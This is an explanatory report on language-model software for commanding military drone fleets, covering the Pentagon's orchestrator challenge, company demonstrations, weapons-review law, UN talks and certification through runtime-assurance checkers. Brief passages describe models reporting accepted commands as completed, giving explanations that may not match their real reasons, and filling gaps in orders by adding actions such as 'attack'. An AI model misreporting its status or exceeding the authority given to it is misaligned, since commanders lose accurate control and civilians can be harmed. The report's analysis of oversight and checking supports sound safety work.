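Until software can judge when an order is out of date, an isolated vehicle should have less freedom than a lieutenant would. The order can expire at a set time or event, such as 1800 or the convoy's arrival, after which the vehicles return. Before then, they can continue with anything that would do little harm if the order were out of date. If two quadcopters watch an empty road for an hour, they waste some battery, and the commander can send them out again. An unapproved flight over the village is harder to justify with an hour-old order, and an attack based on that order could not be undone.

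## Military programs and company demonstrations

The Pentagon wants software that can run a mixed fleet from plain-language orders even when radio links are intermittent, and companies are competing to build it. The competition's results should be some of the best evidence of how such software works with military operators, but the Pentagon has not released them. Companies have also held their own demonstrations, mostly without publishing measurements.

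### The orchestrator challenge

DIU, the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge on January 13, 2026. The Warfare Group continues the work of Replicator, an earlier effort to buy thousands of small autonomous drones quickly. Replicator missed its delivery goal, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026), but the larger problem is that commanders can't spare a person to fly each drone. The Navy's earlier experiments with groups of robots were modest, including one in which about a dozen boats performed very simple maneuvers and another that used choreographed movements.

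Companies had 12 days to apply for a share of up to $100 million. DIU divided the work into "sprints" of increasing difficulty. No company can join after the first sprint, and any company that fails a sprint is eliminated. Those that do well can move straight to follow-on contracts. Selected companies had 10 days to prepare for testing, and the later stages were scheduled over the next six months, according to the applicant guidance quoted in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*.

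*SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*, by the Bloomberg reporter Manson, describes five phases of the contest, starting with software alone and moving on to live vehicles. Later phases cover sharing information about targets and finally "launch to termination", so the orchestrator is meant for attacks as well as for jobs like watching a road.

According to NextGen Defense, entrants supply only software, which must work with existing vehicles after minimal changes. AI Spectrum India, a less established outlet, reports that the software must also keep logs, convert speech into a universal command format and choose actions from "platform playbooks". If that is right, a playbook is much like an action library, and someone has to write one for each type of vehicle.

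Under the guidance, the orchestrator must work over intermittent radio links, and it may eventually have to run without access to a data center. It must also show operators realistically what communications are available and what the vehicles are doing on their own, to prevent "false assumptions of control".

To meet the second requirement, the display should distinguish between orders that the station has sent, orders that the vehicle has received, and orders that it has carried out. It should also show the age of the vehicle's last known position. Suppose the commander in the example order taps "return" for quadcopter B while a hill blocks the link. If the screen then shows B as returning, the commander may send another vehicle into the same airspace. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, language models treated accepted commands as completed, and a busy officer could easily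 make the same mistake.

Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, who directs the Warfare Group, also wants the human to understand at all times what the system is doing and why. Software can use the vehicles' data to report what they are doing. Reporting why is harder if the explanation comes from a language model, because the reasons it writes may not be the ones behind its plan.

### Sample commands without a purpose

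Donovan wants troops to state desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language. DIU likewise says the orchestrator translates a commander's intent. But the published sample commands are mostly ordinary tasking. Breaking Defense quotes "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" and an order to "hold position, conserve battery" and await further tasking "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". In *Team Players*, Strachan attributes another example to DIU: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure."

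None of these commands includes a reason, which doctrine ranks above the task. A boat told only to shadow a vessel has no basis for deciding what to do if that vessel meets another and the two separate. If the sprints use only commands like these, a system could win without showing that it can act on a purpose. The few examples in the call for proposals are a poor guide to the full set of test orders, though, which may include reasons.

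The challenge also adds spoken orders, which Breaking Defense considers probably its hardest part. Troops in combat want their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings, so speaking is more practical than typing. But speech recognition can introduce errors before the language model interprets the order. If gunfire drowns out one word, "stay off the road" can become "stay on the road". The system needs to repeat the order back because both versions are sensible and a validator would accept either one.

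### Ten months without published results

The Pentagon announced on November 19, 2026 that the orchestrator program had advanced. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the Pentagon will publish the results when the challenge is complete. The announcement describes the evaluation in general terms and includes no scores, finalists or winners.

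The sprints were originally planned to last six months, until the summer. The delay might be due to unexpectedly difficult work, tests added by the Pentagon, or the Pentagon's reorganization of its drone programs in the fall. The official quoted in the announcement, Max Strasiser, is chief operating officer of Project Agincourt, which is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. The project's chief executive, Owen West, is on leave as DIU director.

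In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that a more recent memo by the two officials sets deadlines for the command. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and the command is to reach initial operating capability by October 1. Vincent's list of milestones includes no date for the orchestrator results, so the Pentagon may have the command in place before the public knows how well people can direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

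### The AI companies

Most of what is public about the entrants comes from Bloomberg, which relied heavily on people who would not be named.

| Company | Reported role | Basis for the report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Technology to turn commanders' instructions into digital ones, through two partner companies | Unnamed people and a bid document; a spokesperson confirmed that two bids included its open-source technology |
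| SpaceX and xAI | Selected to compete, and expected to work on the whole project | Unnamed people; neither company responded to Bloomberg |
| Google | Among the successful applicants, then withdrew on February 11 | Unnamed people; records mention an internal ethics review |
| Anthropic | Submitted a proposal | Unnamed people |

OpenAI's role is the most clearly defined. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), two unnamed people said that OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. Manson later described a bid by Applied Intuition, one of OpenAI's partners, that sets the same limits but calls OpenAI's part "mission control".

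SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI apparently did not accept that division. Their entry is a change for Elon Musk, who signed a 2015 open letter warning about autonomous weapons and has argued for a ban on offensive ones that operate beyond meaningful human control.

Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest after an ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). The timing suggests that the review influenced the decision, but it doesn't prove that ethics was the reason.

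Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic applied to the contest while negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, the company wanted guarantees that nobody would use its AI for domestic surveillance or to control autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight. The Pentagon rejected those restrictions. Applying doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's position, because a model that coordinates drones can leave every decision to attack to a human. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic's proposal did so.

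### Can a model only translate?

Several unnamed defense officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should be limited to translation and should not control how drones behave. They worried that software could turn speech into operational decisions with no human involved.

This makes good engineering sense because other software can check a translator's output before anything moves, as in NELV and the Belgian design, and the controller still keeps the vehicles from colliding if the model fails.

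The difficulty is that a translator can carry over only what the order contains, and the vehicles usually need more. Even DIU's sample commands, which are more explicit than the example order, leave things for someone to decide:

| Command | What a translator can take from the words | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Place crafts 1–5 in echelon left | Which craft, and the formation | Spacing and speed, unless standing procedures fix them |
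| Hold position and conserve battery unless a threat crosses Line Bravo | Where to stay, and the event that ends the wait | What counts as a threat, and what to do when one crosses |
| Shadow a vessel at 20 km and avoid radar exposure | The distance, and the vessel if the operator has marked it | Which instruction gives way if the vehicle can't follow both |

The formation command requires little more than translation, because once a unit has written down its usual spacing, any competent reader would produce the same instruction.

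The command about Line Bravo is different. In temporal logic, its main part is roughly:

    holding W threat_past_bravo

W is the "weak until" operator, so the formula means "the vehicles hold position until a threat is past Line Bravo, if that ever happens". This is a faithful translation, and it doesn't specify what the vehicles should do next. They could report the threat and keep holding, withdraw, follow it or attack it. A model that adds "attack", even one described as a translator, makes the most important decision in the mission.

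The shadowing command may be impossible to follow in full. A radar's line of sight over the sea extends farther for taller objects, and a common approximation for the distance in kilometers is:

    distance = 4.12 × (√radar height + √object height)

Both heights are in meters. If the vessel's radar is 20 meters above the water, anything at 20 km that rises more than about 15 centimeters above the surface is in its line of sight, including almost any drone boat. The radar might still miss a small boat among the waves, but the orchestrator has to choose between keeping the distance and dropping farther back, because the wording doesn't rank the two instructions.

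Strachan notes that language models tend to fill gaps with assumptions, and argues that people should state any delegated authority clearly, make it reversible and never leave the software to infer it. This is sound advice for weapons, but it is harder to apply to every gap in an order, because an order without gaps would be as long as the ones that doctrine warns against.

To keep translation separate from decisions, which are left to a person, the model can mark missing instructions as missing instead of filling them in, as the agents built by Tzanis and Klontzas do. Its output could include the field "action if a threat crosses: not specified", and other software could ask the commander to specify the action before the vehicles leave.

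A rule that confines the language model to translating the commander's decisions is practical before departure. If the link fails afterward, new decisions have to come from instructions that people approved beforehand or from the software itself, so the rule works only in situations those instructions cover. Breaking Defense describes the challenge as requiring a system that adapts its plan to new information without stopping to ask a human what to do. If a tree falls across the north road and no playbook covers it, the software has to decide what the convoy needs, or the vehicles will continue a pointless task.

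Withholding authority over weapons from the model is still worthwhile, because it limits the damage from a bad translation. If separate software blocks every attack until a person approves it, that person can refuse when the model wrongly adds "attack" to the Line Bravo command. But even without authority over weapons or flight controls, a model handling the example order could place the convoy on the wrong road and turn both cameras away from the danger. The commander would then make every later decision with bad information.

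The limits on OpenAI's role also depend on how its partners build the rest of the system. The spokesperson said the bids used open-source technology, and a company can generally run and modify an openly available model on its own computers. TACOS used such a model from OpenAI for planning and replanning, which go well beyond translation. Because the same model can do either job, the surrounding software and the contract have to limit it to translation.

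### Demonstrations of language control

Companies outside the big AI laboratories have already shown systems that resemble the proposed orchestrator. The startup Scout AI (2026) gave the most detailed account in a February video of its Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, filmed in Central California with one ground vehicle and several drones.

In the video, a commander enters an objective. Fury writes a plan and waits for approval, then assigns tasks to each vehicle in ordinary language and adjusts the plan as video and position data come in. When one drone identifies the target vehicle, Fury redirects the others and plans their next actions. The mission ends with a damage assessment. To control an unfamiliar vehicle, Fury reads its documentation and writes JSON commands in the format the vehicle accepts, without changes to the flight software.

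New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* describes Fury as a large language model or a vision-language-action model, which connects images and language to actions. Fury therefore plans tasks as well as translating orders. In an example from the article, which draws on company material, a commander says "find the red vehicle" and Fury works out how to do it. The article ends with the worry that such a system could invent plans detached from reality and persist in carrying them out.

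The demonstration is good evidence that a language model can turn one order into tasks for different vehicles. But Scout AI did not report how many attempts it made, how often they failed, how long planning took or how often people intervened, and it named no outside observers. The successful run in the video could have been the first attempt or the thirtieth. The company says that nobody scripted or manually operated the vehicles. It also claims that Fury works with degraded communications, but does not say what condition the links were in during filming.

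According to the press release, the commander approved the plan before the mission and then supervised it. Scout AI mentions no second approval after a drone had found the target. The commander may therefore have approved an attack based on a description of a vehicle, before any drone had found one that matched. If more than one vehicle fits the description, the choice of which to attack comes after the approval.

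Later publicity makes the human's role sound smaller. Intelligence Community News reports that Scout AI has demonstrated a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission" by AI agents and booked $11 million in Pentagon contracts in its first year. If this refers to the same demonstration, "fully autonomous" can only apply to the steps after the commander approved the plan.

BAE Systems makes similar claims about a controller that takes spoken or written orders. *Stop operating drones. Start commanding swarms* (2026), on the website of the company's drone maker, Malloy Aeronautics, describes a swarm in which each vehicle makes local decisions and the others reorganize if one drops out. The company says it is already demonstrating coordinated behavior across several air and ground systems. It gives no test figures and doesn't identify who watched the demonstrations or what software interprets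 the orders.

The design could suit a jammed battlefield, because losing any one vehicle would not stop the rest. However, vehicles can reorganize without understanding an order. Giacomossi and colleagues showed in simulation that eight drones can redistribute a search area without a language model.

Primordial Labs has shown its technology to more outsiders. Its product, Anura, lets a person control uncrewed vehicles by voice. The company says it has demonstrated voice-controlled drones in the field to the Army's special operators and to journalists, including some from Breaking Defense. This is stronger evidence than a promotional video, but neither Breaking Defense nor Strachan gives error rates or says whether Anura uses a large language model.

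Robots can be controlled by voice without a language model. According to Strachan, the Army's Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface used statistical classifiers to infer what a soldier wanted from a robot, and it supported two-way conversation. Such a classifier picks from meanings that its designers anticipated. It could recognize "go to the bridge" in many phrasings, but it would need a prepared category to use "so the convoy can reach the bridge".

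A company can reasonably choose an order that its system handles well for a sales demonstration, but the result reveals little about how the system would handle other orders. A fair test of any of these systems would have officers who had never used the software write their own orders. It would count every attempt and record how often the operator had to rephrase an order or take over, and whether the plan matched what the officer meant.

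### Swarms that need no language model

The most widely reported live test this year is not known to have used a language model. On January 8, 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, troops launched four small drones toward a column of inflatable tanks. One drone led, and the other three, carrying live explosives, struck three targets almost simultaneously. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reports that special operations forces, Marines and Air Force explosives specialists took part. The test was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project for testing new ways to fight with and against AI.

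Accounts of who chose the targets differ. A narrator in the Pentagon's video said the lead drone would identify what to hit. The software company Auterion told Breaking Defense that a human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software. In its announcement, Auterion (2026) likewise says the operator assigned objectives and authorized the use of force. Its swarm software, Nemyx, then handled navigation and formation, kept the drones apart and steered them into the targets.

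Both accounts could be true if the lead drone's camera found the tanks and the operator marked them. Nemyx lets operators mark targets this way. At an Army exercise in the Pacific, an operator used the feature to mark four vehicles and the drones then attacked them, according to Rozouvan in *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*. When DefenseScoop asked whether and how the Florida test used AI, a defense official did not specify.

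Marking a target on a screen removes most of the problem that a language model is supposed to solve. The software receives a particular object instead of a phrase such as "the blue truck", and it doesn't have to infer why the operator wants it destroyed. This works well when the operator can see the target and the task is to hit it. It would help less with the example order, in which the commander wants two drones and a robot to watch for problems that nobody can mark yet.

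Auterion says the test validated one operator's ability to strike several targets in a contested and operationally realistic environment. The targets were inflatable tanks, which couldn't shoot back, and three hits in one demonstration are limited evidence of reliability. If each drone independently had an 80% chance of hitting its target, all three would hit in about half of such demonstrations.

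Other tests of swarm software involved more aircraft. DroneXL (2025) reported in December that Nemyx had coordinated ten aircraft from three manufacturers, with human operators guiding them, at a demonstration for government customers in Munich. Rozouvan reports a swarm of at least 20, and Auterion's chief executive says the design can support hundreds. These numbers measure how many aircraft the software can coordinate, not how well it interprets an order.

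Armies still have soldiers program swarms, a task Donovan hopes to make unnecessary. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes Australian, British and American soldiers programming swarms on Salisbury Plain in England, where the drones picked out targets in woodland. Programming takes longer than speaking, but it makes people decide details in advance that a language model might otherwise guess.

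The Pentagon planned a second Swarm Forge event for June 22–26, again at Camp Blanding. Jamison (2026) reports in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* that it chose 25 companies from 133 submissions, some to demonstrate their systems and others to observe. Auterion and Scout AI were both on the list. Testing their systems with the same targets and operators would be useful, especially if some operators could mark the target on a screen and others had to describe it in words.

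## Legal weapons review and certification

Before armed forces field an orchestrator, lawyers have to decide whether its use would be lawful and engineers whether it is reliable enough. Both need to know how the software will behave, which is hard to predict for a language model.

### Article 36 and the states outside it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties to the protocol. Each state conducts its own weapons reviews, and the article does not provide for outside inspection or require states to publish the results. Only a minority of the parties have publicly described a standing review procedure.

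Reviewers check whether a specific ban, such as the one on blinding lasers, applies to the weapon. They also consider whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. They judge the weapon by its normal or expected use, so a rifle passes even though someone could shoot a civilian with it. For a language model, expected use includes common misreadings of orders, so reviewers need an estimate of how often the model misreads them.

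The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and India, Israel and Türkiye are not parties to it either. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law requires these states to conduct reviews. The Pentagon has required reviews since 1974, three years before the protocol was adopted, and lawyers in the military services do much of the work. However, US policy refers to weapons and weapon systems, while Article 36 also covers means and methods of warfare. This difference could affect whether software that doesn't fire weapons itself has to be reviewed.

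### Is tasking software a weapon?

A weapon is the object that causes harm, such as a missile. "Means of warfare" is broader and usually includes equipment that helps deliver the harm, such as a launcher or a targeting system. A method of warfare is a way of fighting. Decision-support software gives people information, such as a weather forecast, and leaves the decision to them.

A lawyer could argue that an orchestrator is decision support because it writes a plan, a person approves the plan, and other software moves the vehicles. Armies don't send every planning tool for legal weapons review. The opposing argument is that the plan determines where armed vehicles go and what their cameras point at, and therefore what anyone can attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, treats the software "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its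 own right and calls for new definitions to match. A lawyer could also argue that the software is not a weapon but that letting it divide up an attack is a new method of warfare.

| Classification | What follows |
|---|---|
| Weapon, or part of one | Lawyers review the whole system, including the model |
| Means of warfare | Parties to the protocol must review it; US policy clearly covers it only if it belongs to a weapon system |
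| Method of warfare | Lawyers review how units use it, such as who approves a plan and when |
| Decision support | No weapons review; the commander must still obey the law of war |

The three vehicles in the example order are unarmed and only watch a road, so most reviewers would probably classify the software as decision support. Its use could still lead to unlawful outcomes, because forces must respect medical facilities and an unarmed robot can obstruct a clinic. The classification becomes doubtful if the quadcopters' reports go straight to an artillery battery, because a report that wrongly describes a parked truck as a threat could then start an attack.

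Now suppose quadcopter B is armed and the commander sends this constructed version:

> Watch the north road so the convoy can reach the bridge by 1800. Stop anything that threatens it. Keep radio traffic low.

"Stop" could mean block, warn or destroy, and the order doesn't specify what counts as a threat. The limit on radio traffic now makes the software less likely to request approval before it fires. A pickup truck speeding toward the convoy at 1700 could be carrying attackers or a family taking an injured person to the clinic.

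A system that selects a truck as a target and attacks it without a person's involvement is an autonomous weapon, whatever its supplier calls it. The system is closer to an ordinary guided weapon if an operator examines the truck and selects it as the target, although lawyers should still review it. Classification is harder when an operator approves a plan at 1600 that includes "attack any vehicle that approaches the convoy at speed", because the operator has approved only a description, and the software applies it to a particular truck at 1700.

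### American and British policy

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A supplier would need a very loose reading of "specific" to argue that "any vehicle that approaches at speed" is such a group.

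The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must generally approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are some defensive systems, such as those protecting crewed ships from incoming missiles. An orchestrator that leaves every choice of target to an operator could therefore avoid the senior review, but the weapons it directs would still need testing and legal review.

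Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rewrite of DoD Directive 3000.09 expanded the policy from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits on development. It is hard to judge how well the review process works. In *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), DefenseScoop described months of questions to the Pentagon about how it was carrying out the reviews.

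On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and review it every year. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would manage the risks if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favors an update because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A new text may already have replaced the 2023 wording, so anyone applying these definitions should check which version is in force.

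Legal review may also become more important. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon has ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. A supplier that accepted this term could not limit its model to translating orders if the Pentagon wanted it to do more.

The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol, so Article 36 binds it. In its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life. Like the American phrase, this lets the amount of involvement depend on the circumstances. The ministry's 2024 rules on dependable AI, JSP 936, apply to AI across defense, not just to weapons. A British orchestrator would therefore face formal scrutiny even if the lawyers called it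 decision support. This seems the better approach, because an orchestrator that misreads an order can do serious harm whether or not it is classed as a weapon.

### The UN talks

International talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, have not produced a more exact rule. On September 4, 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, a group of government experts adopted a list of elements for a possible agreement. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said in a UN transcript of preparations for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the elements include a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for control and human judgment, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. Those measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and likely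 effects in different circumstances.

The December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), suggests what control might involve. It called for a human to assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. In the armed example, a person who approved the plan at 1600 could assess the general rule but not the truck.

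Governments changed the text before adopting it, and they disagree about what the adopted version means. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute. Russia's delegate argued that each state should choose its own forms of control. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that the words "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control.

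The review conference ended in Geneva on November 21. The parties extended the expert group's work through 2027 and 2028 so it can draft an instrument, but put off deciding whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The United States had proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty.

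For at least two years, the existing law of war and national policy will still govern orchestrators. Even a strong treaty might not cover an orchestrator that only sends unarmed drones to watch a road, because the talks concern systems that identify, select and attack targets.

### Why the same order can produce different plans

A legal reviewer may not be able to determine exactly what the software will do with an order, because language models are usually nondeterministic and can produce different outputs from the same input.

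The main reason is sampling. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. If the model gives "north" a probability of 0.8 and "south" 0.2, about one run in five continues with "south". Engineers can turn sampling off by setting a value called the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token.

Small differences can remain because of the hardware. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A processor may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling. If two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterward may differ. In 2025, the company Thinking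 Machines Lab sent one model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The company also showed that engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of the calculations, though this makes the model slower.

Updates can also cause a familiar order to produce an unfamiliar plan. A supplier that replaces the model or edits its standing instructions has supplied a different system, but the officer who sent the order may not know that.

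A unit can remove all three causes by setting the temperature to zero, running the model on software that fixes the order of the calculations, and freezing the model, the prompt and the hardware. The same input will then always produce the same plan. This lets investigators replay a failed mission, but it does little to show that the plans are good, because the model will repeat its bad plans too. A deterministic model can still plan for a convoy on the north road when the order begins "Watch the north road" and for one coming from the south when the order begins "Keep eyes on the north road".

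Testers cannot try every wording of an order. The example order has about five parts, and if an officer could phrase each in ten ways, there would be 100,000 versions. The prompt also contains the time, the map and the battery levels, so the exact input from a test may never occur again.

### What 300 clean tests prove

Testers can at least estimate how often the software fails. Suppose it fails on a fraction *p* of orders. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, set that chance to 5%:

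    (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
    p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 tests produce no failures, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than about 1%. A single failure would raise that bound to about 1.6%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A unit that sends ten orders a day would send 300 in a month. If 1% of orders are misread, it should expect about three misread orders in that month and would have a 95% chance of at least one.

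The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If testers write 30 orders and reword each one ten times, they have 300 results. But if the model treats all versions of an order alike, only 30 of those results are independent, and the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%.

The bound applies only to orders like those in the test. Suppose 5% of a unit's orders involve a medical site. A random set of 300 would include about 15 of them, and a perfect record on 15 orders rules out only failure rates above 18%. Testers who care about medical sites therefore need several hundred orders that involve them. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) has written realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, with legal questions for each. UNIDIR wrote them for diplomats and lawyers, but testers could adapt them as a possible source of such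 orders.

An enemy can deliberately create situations that confuse the software. If putting an ambulance beside the road works, the enemy may do so every day, and the failure rate from the tests will no longer apply.

### How aviation certifies software

Aviation regulators have never relied on such tests alone. For failures that could destroy an airliner, they aim for less than one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years with one aircraft flying nonstop.

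Developers instead have to show how they built the software. Under DO-178C, the main standard, they must trace each requirement through the design to the source code and tests, and trace the code back to a requirement. At the strictest level, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a geofence, an inspector could start with the requirement "the vehicle shall not leave this area", find the code that compares the vehicle's position with the boundary, and read the tests for that code.

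This method does not work for a language model. An engineer can trace the code that runs the model, because it is mostly multiplication and addition. But the model's behavior comes from billions of learned numbers, and nobody can identify which ones implement "keep the clinic entrance clear". The code could fully meet the standard even if the model parks the robot across the entrance.

Newer guidance adapts the method to machine learning. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommended that developers define the conditions in which a model will operate, show that the training and test data cover those conditions, and test the model on data it has not seen. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in use, which is harder to approve because it can change after testing.

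This approach suits a camera system that recognizes runways, because engineers can list the relevant distances, angles, lighting and weather, and collect pictures of each. It is much less suited to free-text orders, because nobody can list everything an officer might mean. A unit could shorten the list by limiting officers to a few dozen sentence patterns, but giving an order would then be close to choosing from a menu.

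### Certifying the checker instead

The most practical proposal is to certify a simple checker and treat the model as untrusted. In this design, called runtime assurance, a small, separate program blocks actions that break a rule, as in the drone system PEACE. It can also switch to a simple backup behavior, such as returning to base. ASTM International, a standards organization, has published F3269, a standard practice for using this design in aircraft. Developers can write the checker by the traditional method because it is short and its requirements are exact.

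The checker can make violations much rarer, but it must have its own reliable information, and the model must have no way to change the rules. Suppose the model proposes to leave the permitted area on one order in 100, and the checker misses one violation in 100,000. If the two failures are independent, a vehicle leaves the area on one order in ten million. The model can also change without invalidating the evidence for the checker.

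Like any validator, the checker can't catch a misread order. If the model places the convoy on the wrong road once in 100 orders, the checker doesn't lower that rate, so testing and the commander's backbrief have to catch the errors.

The vehicle's backup behavior, returning, can also leave the convoy unwatched. Certification shows that the vehicle will return when its rules require it, but it doesn't show whether returning serves the mission.

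The checker is most valuable for weapons, where refusing to act is usually the safer mistake. For the armed version of the order, it could block every attack unless an operator has authorized that target, the target is on the north road, and the time is before 1800. These limits fit the experts' earlier conclusion, summarized in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. Lawyers could then focus on a few pages of code and on how the operator decides whether to authorize a target.

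They would still have to examine that decision closely. The checker can confirm that someone authorized an attack on the pickup truck, but not that the truck was hostile. If the model has described it as "hostile vehicle approaching", a hurried operator may simply agree.

### When an update needs a new review

A legal review covers the version of a system that lawyers examined, but language models change often. The 2023 US directive requires a new senior review when a modified autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. It also requires developers to retest a system after changes, to make sure the changes haven't weakened critical safety features. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* says the UN experts concluded that year that states must ensure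 compliance with the law throughout a weapon's life.

The difficulty is deciding which changes are substantial. For ordinary software, the number of changed lines gives a rough idea. For a language model, a small edit to the prompt can matter more than a new version of the model. In the AeroGen tests, adding information to the prompt raised the success rate from 8% to 100% without any change to the model. A sensible policy for an orchestrator might be:

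| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New, retrained or compressed model | Repeat all the tests; repeat the legal review if the model helps to choose or attack targets |
| New standing instructions or examples in the prompt | The same |
| New map, weather or battery data | No new review, provided the tests covered similar data |
| New processor or software for running the model | Repeat a sample of tests; repeat them all if the plans differ |
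| "Attack" added to the action library | New legal review, even if the model is the same |
| New rule or code in the checker | Certify the checker again |

Passing the old tests again doesn't prove that an update is harmless. A model that fails on one order in 1,000 has about a 74% chance of passing all 300 tests in a suite. If an update makes failures five times as common, the model still has about a 22% chance of passing them all. Testers should also compare the old and new versions' plans for each order and have an officer examine the differences.

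To apply any such policy, the military has to control when the model changes. A supplier that hosts the model could update it between the review and the mission. Running a frozen copy on military computers avoids this, but the copy will fall behind newer models and may keep known faults for longer. Commanders will be tempted to call a useful update minor, especially in wartime, so before the first update arrives, the lawyers and testers should agree on which changes trigger a new review.

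### Who answers for a misread order

A state is responsible if its forces break international law. The UN experts affirmed in 2022 that this also applies when the forces use autonomous weapons. A government therefore can't escape responsibility by blaming a language model that misread an order, or the model's supplier.

The legal liability of individuals is less clear. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told NPR that the commander remains accountable for the lawful use of force and that "you cannot hold a machine accountable". Under Army doctrine, too, commanders can delegate authority but never responsibility. But prosecutors generally have to prove intent or knowledge to convict someone of a war crime, and a commander who ordered the vehicles to stop threats may not have known that the model would treat an improvised ambulance as a threat.

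Commanders can also be criminally liable for failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates. That rule fits software poorly because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and software can't commit one. A commander who knew that the system often misread such orders and used it anyway would be easier to hold responsible, at least under military discipline and, in some courts, for recklessness. Test results therefore matter after an accident as well as before fielding, because they show what the commander could have known.

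Stop Killer Robots (2026) argues that responsibility is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. The armed example supports this. Military law could make the commander responsible for everything quadcopter B does, but if the radio link is down and the model picks the target, the commander cannot prevent a mistaken attack. Assigning responsibility to the commander would then satisfy a rule without making such an attack less likely.

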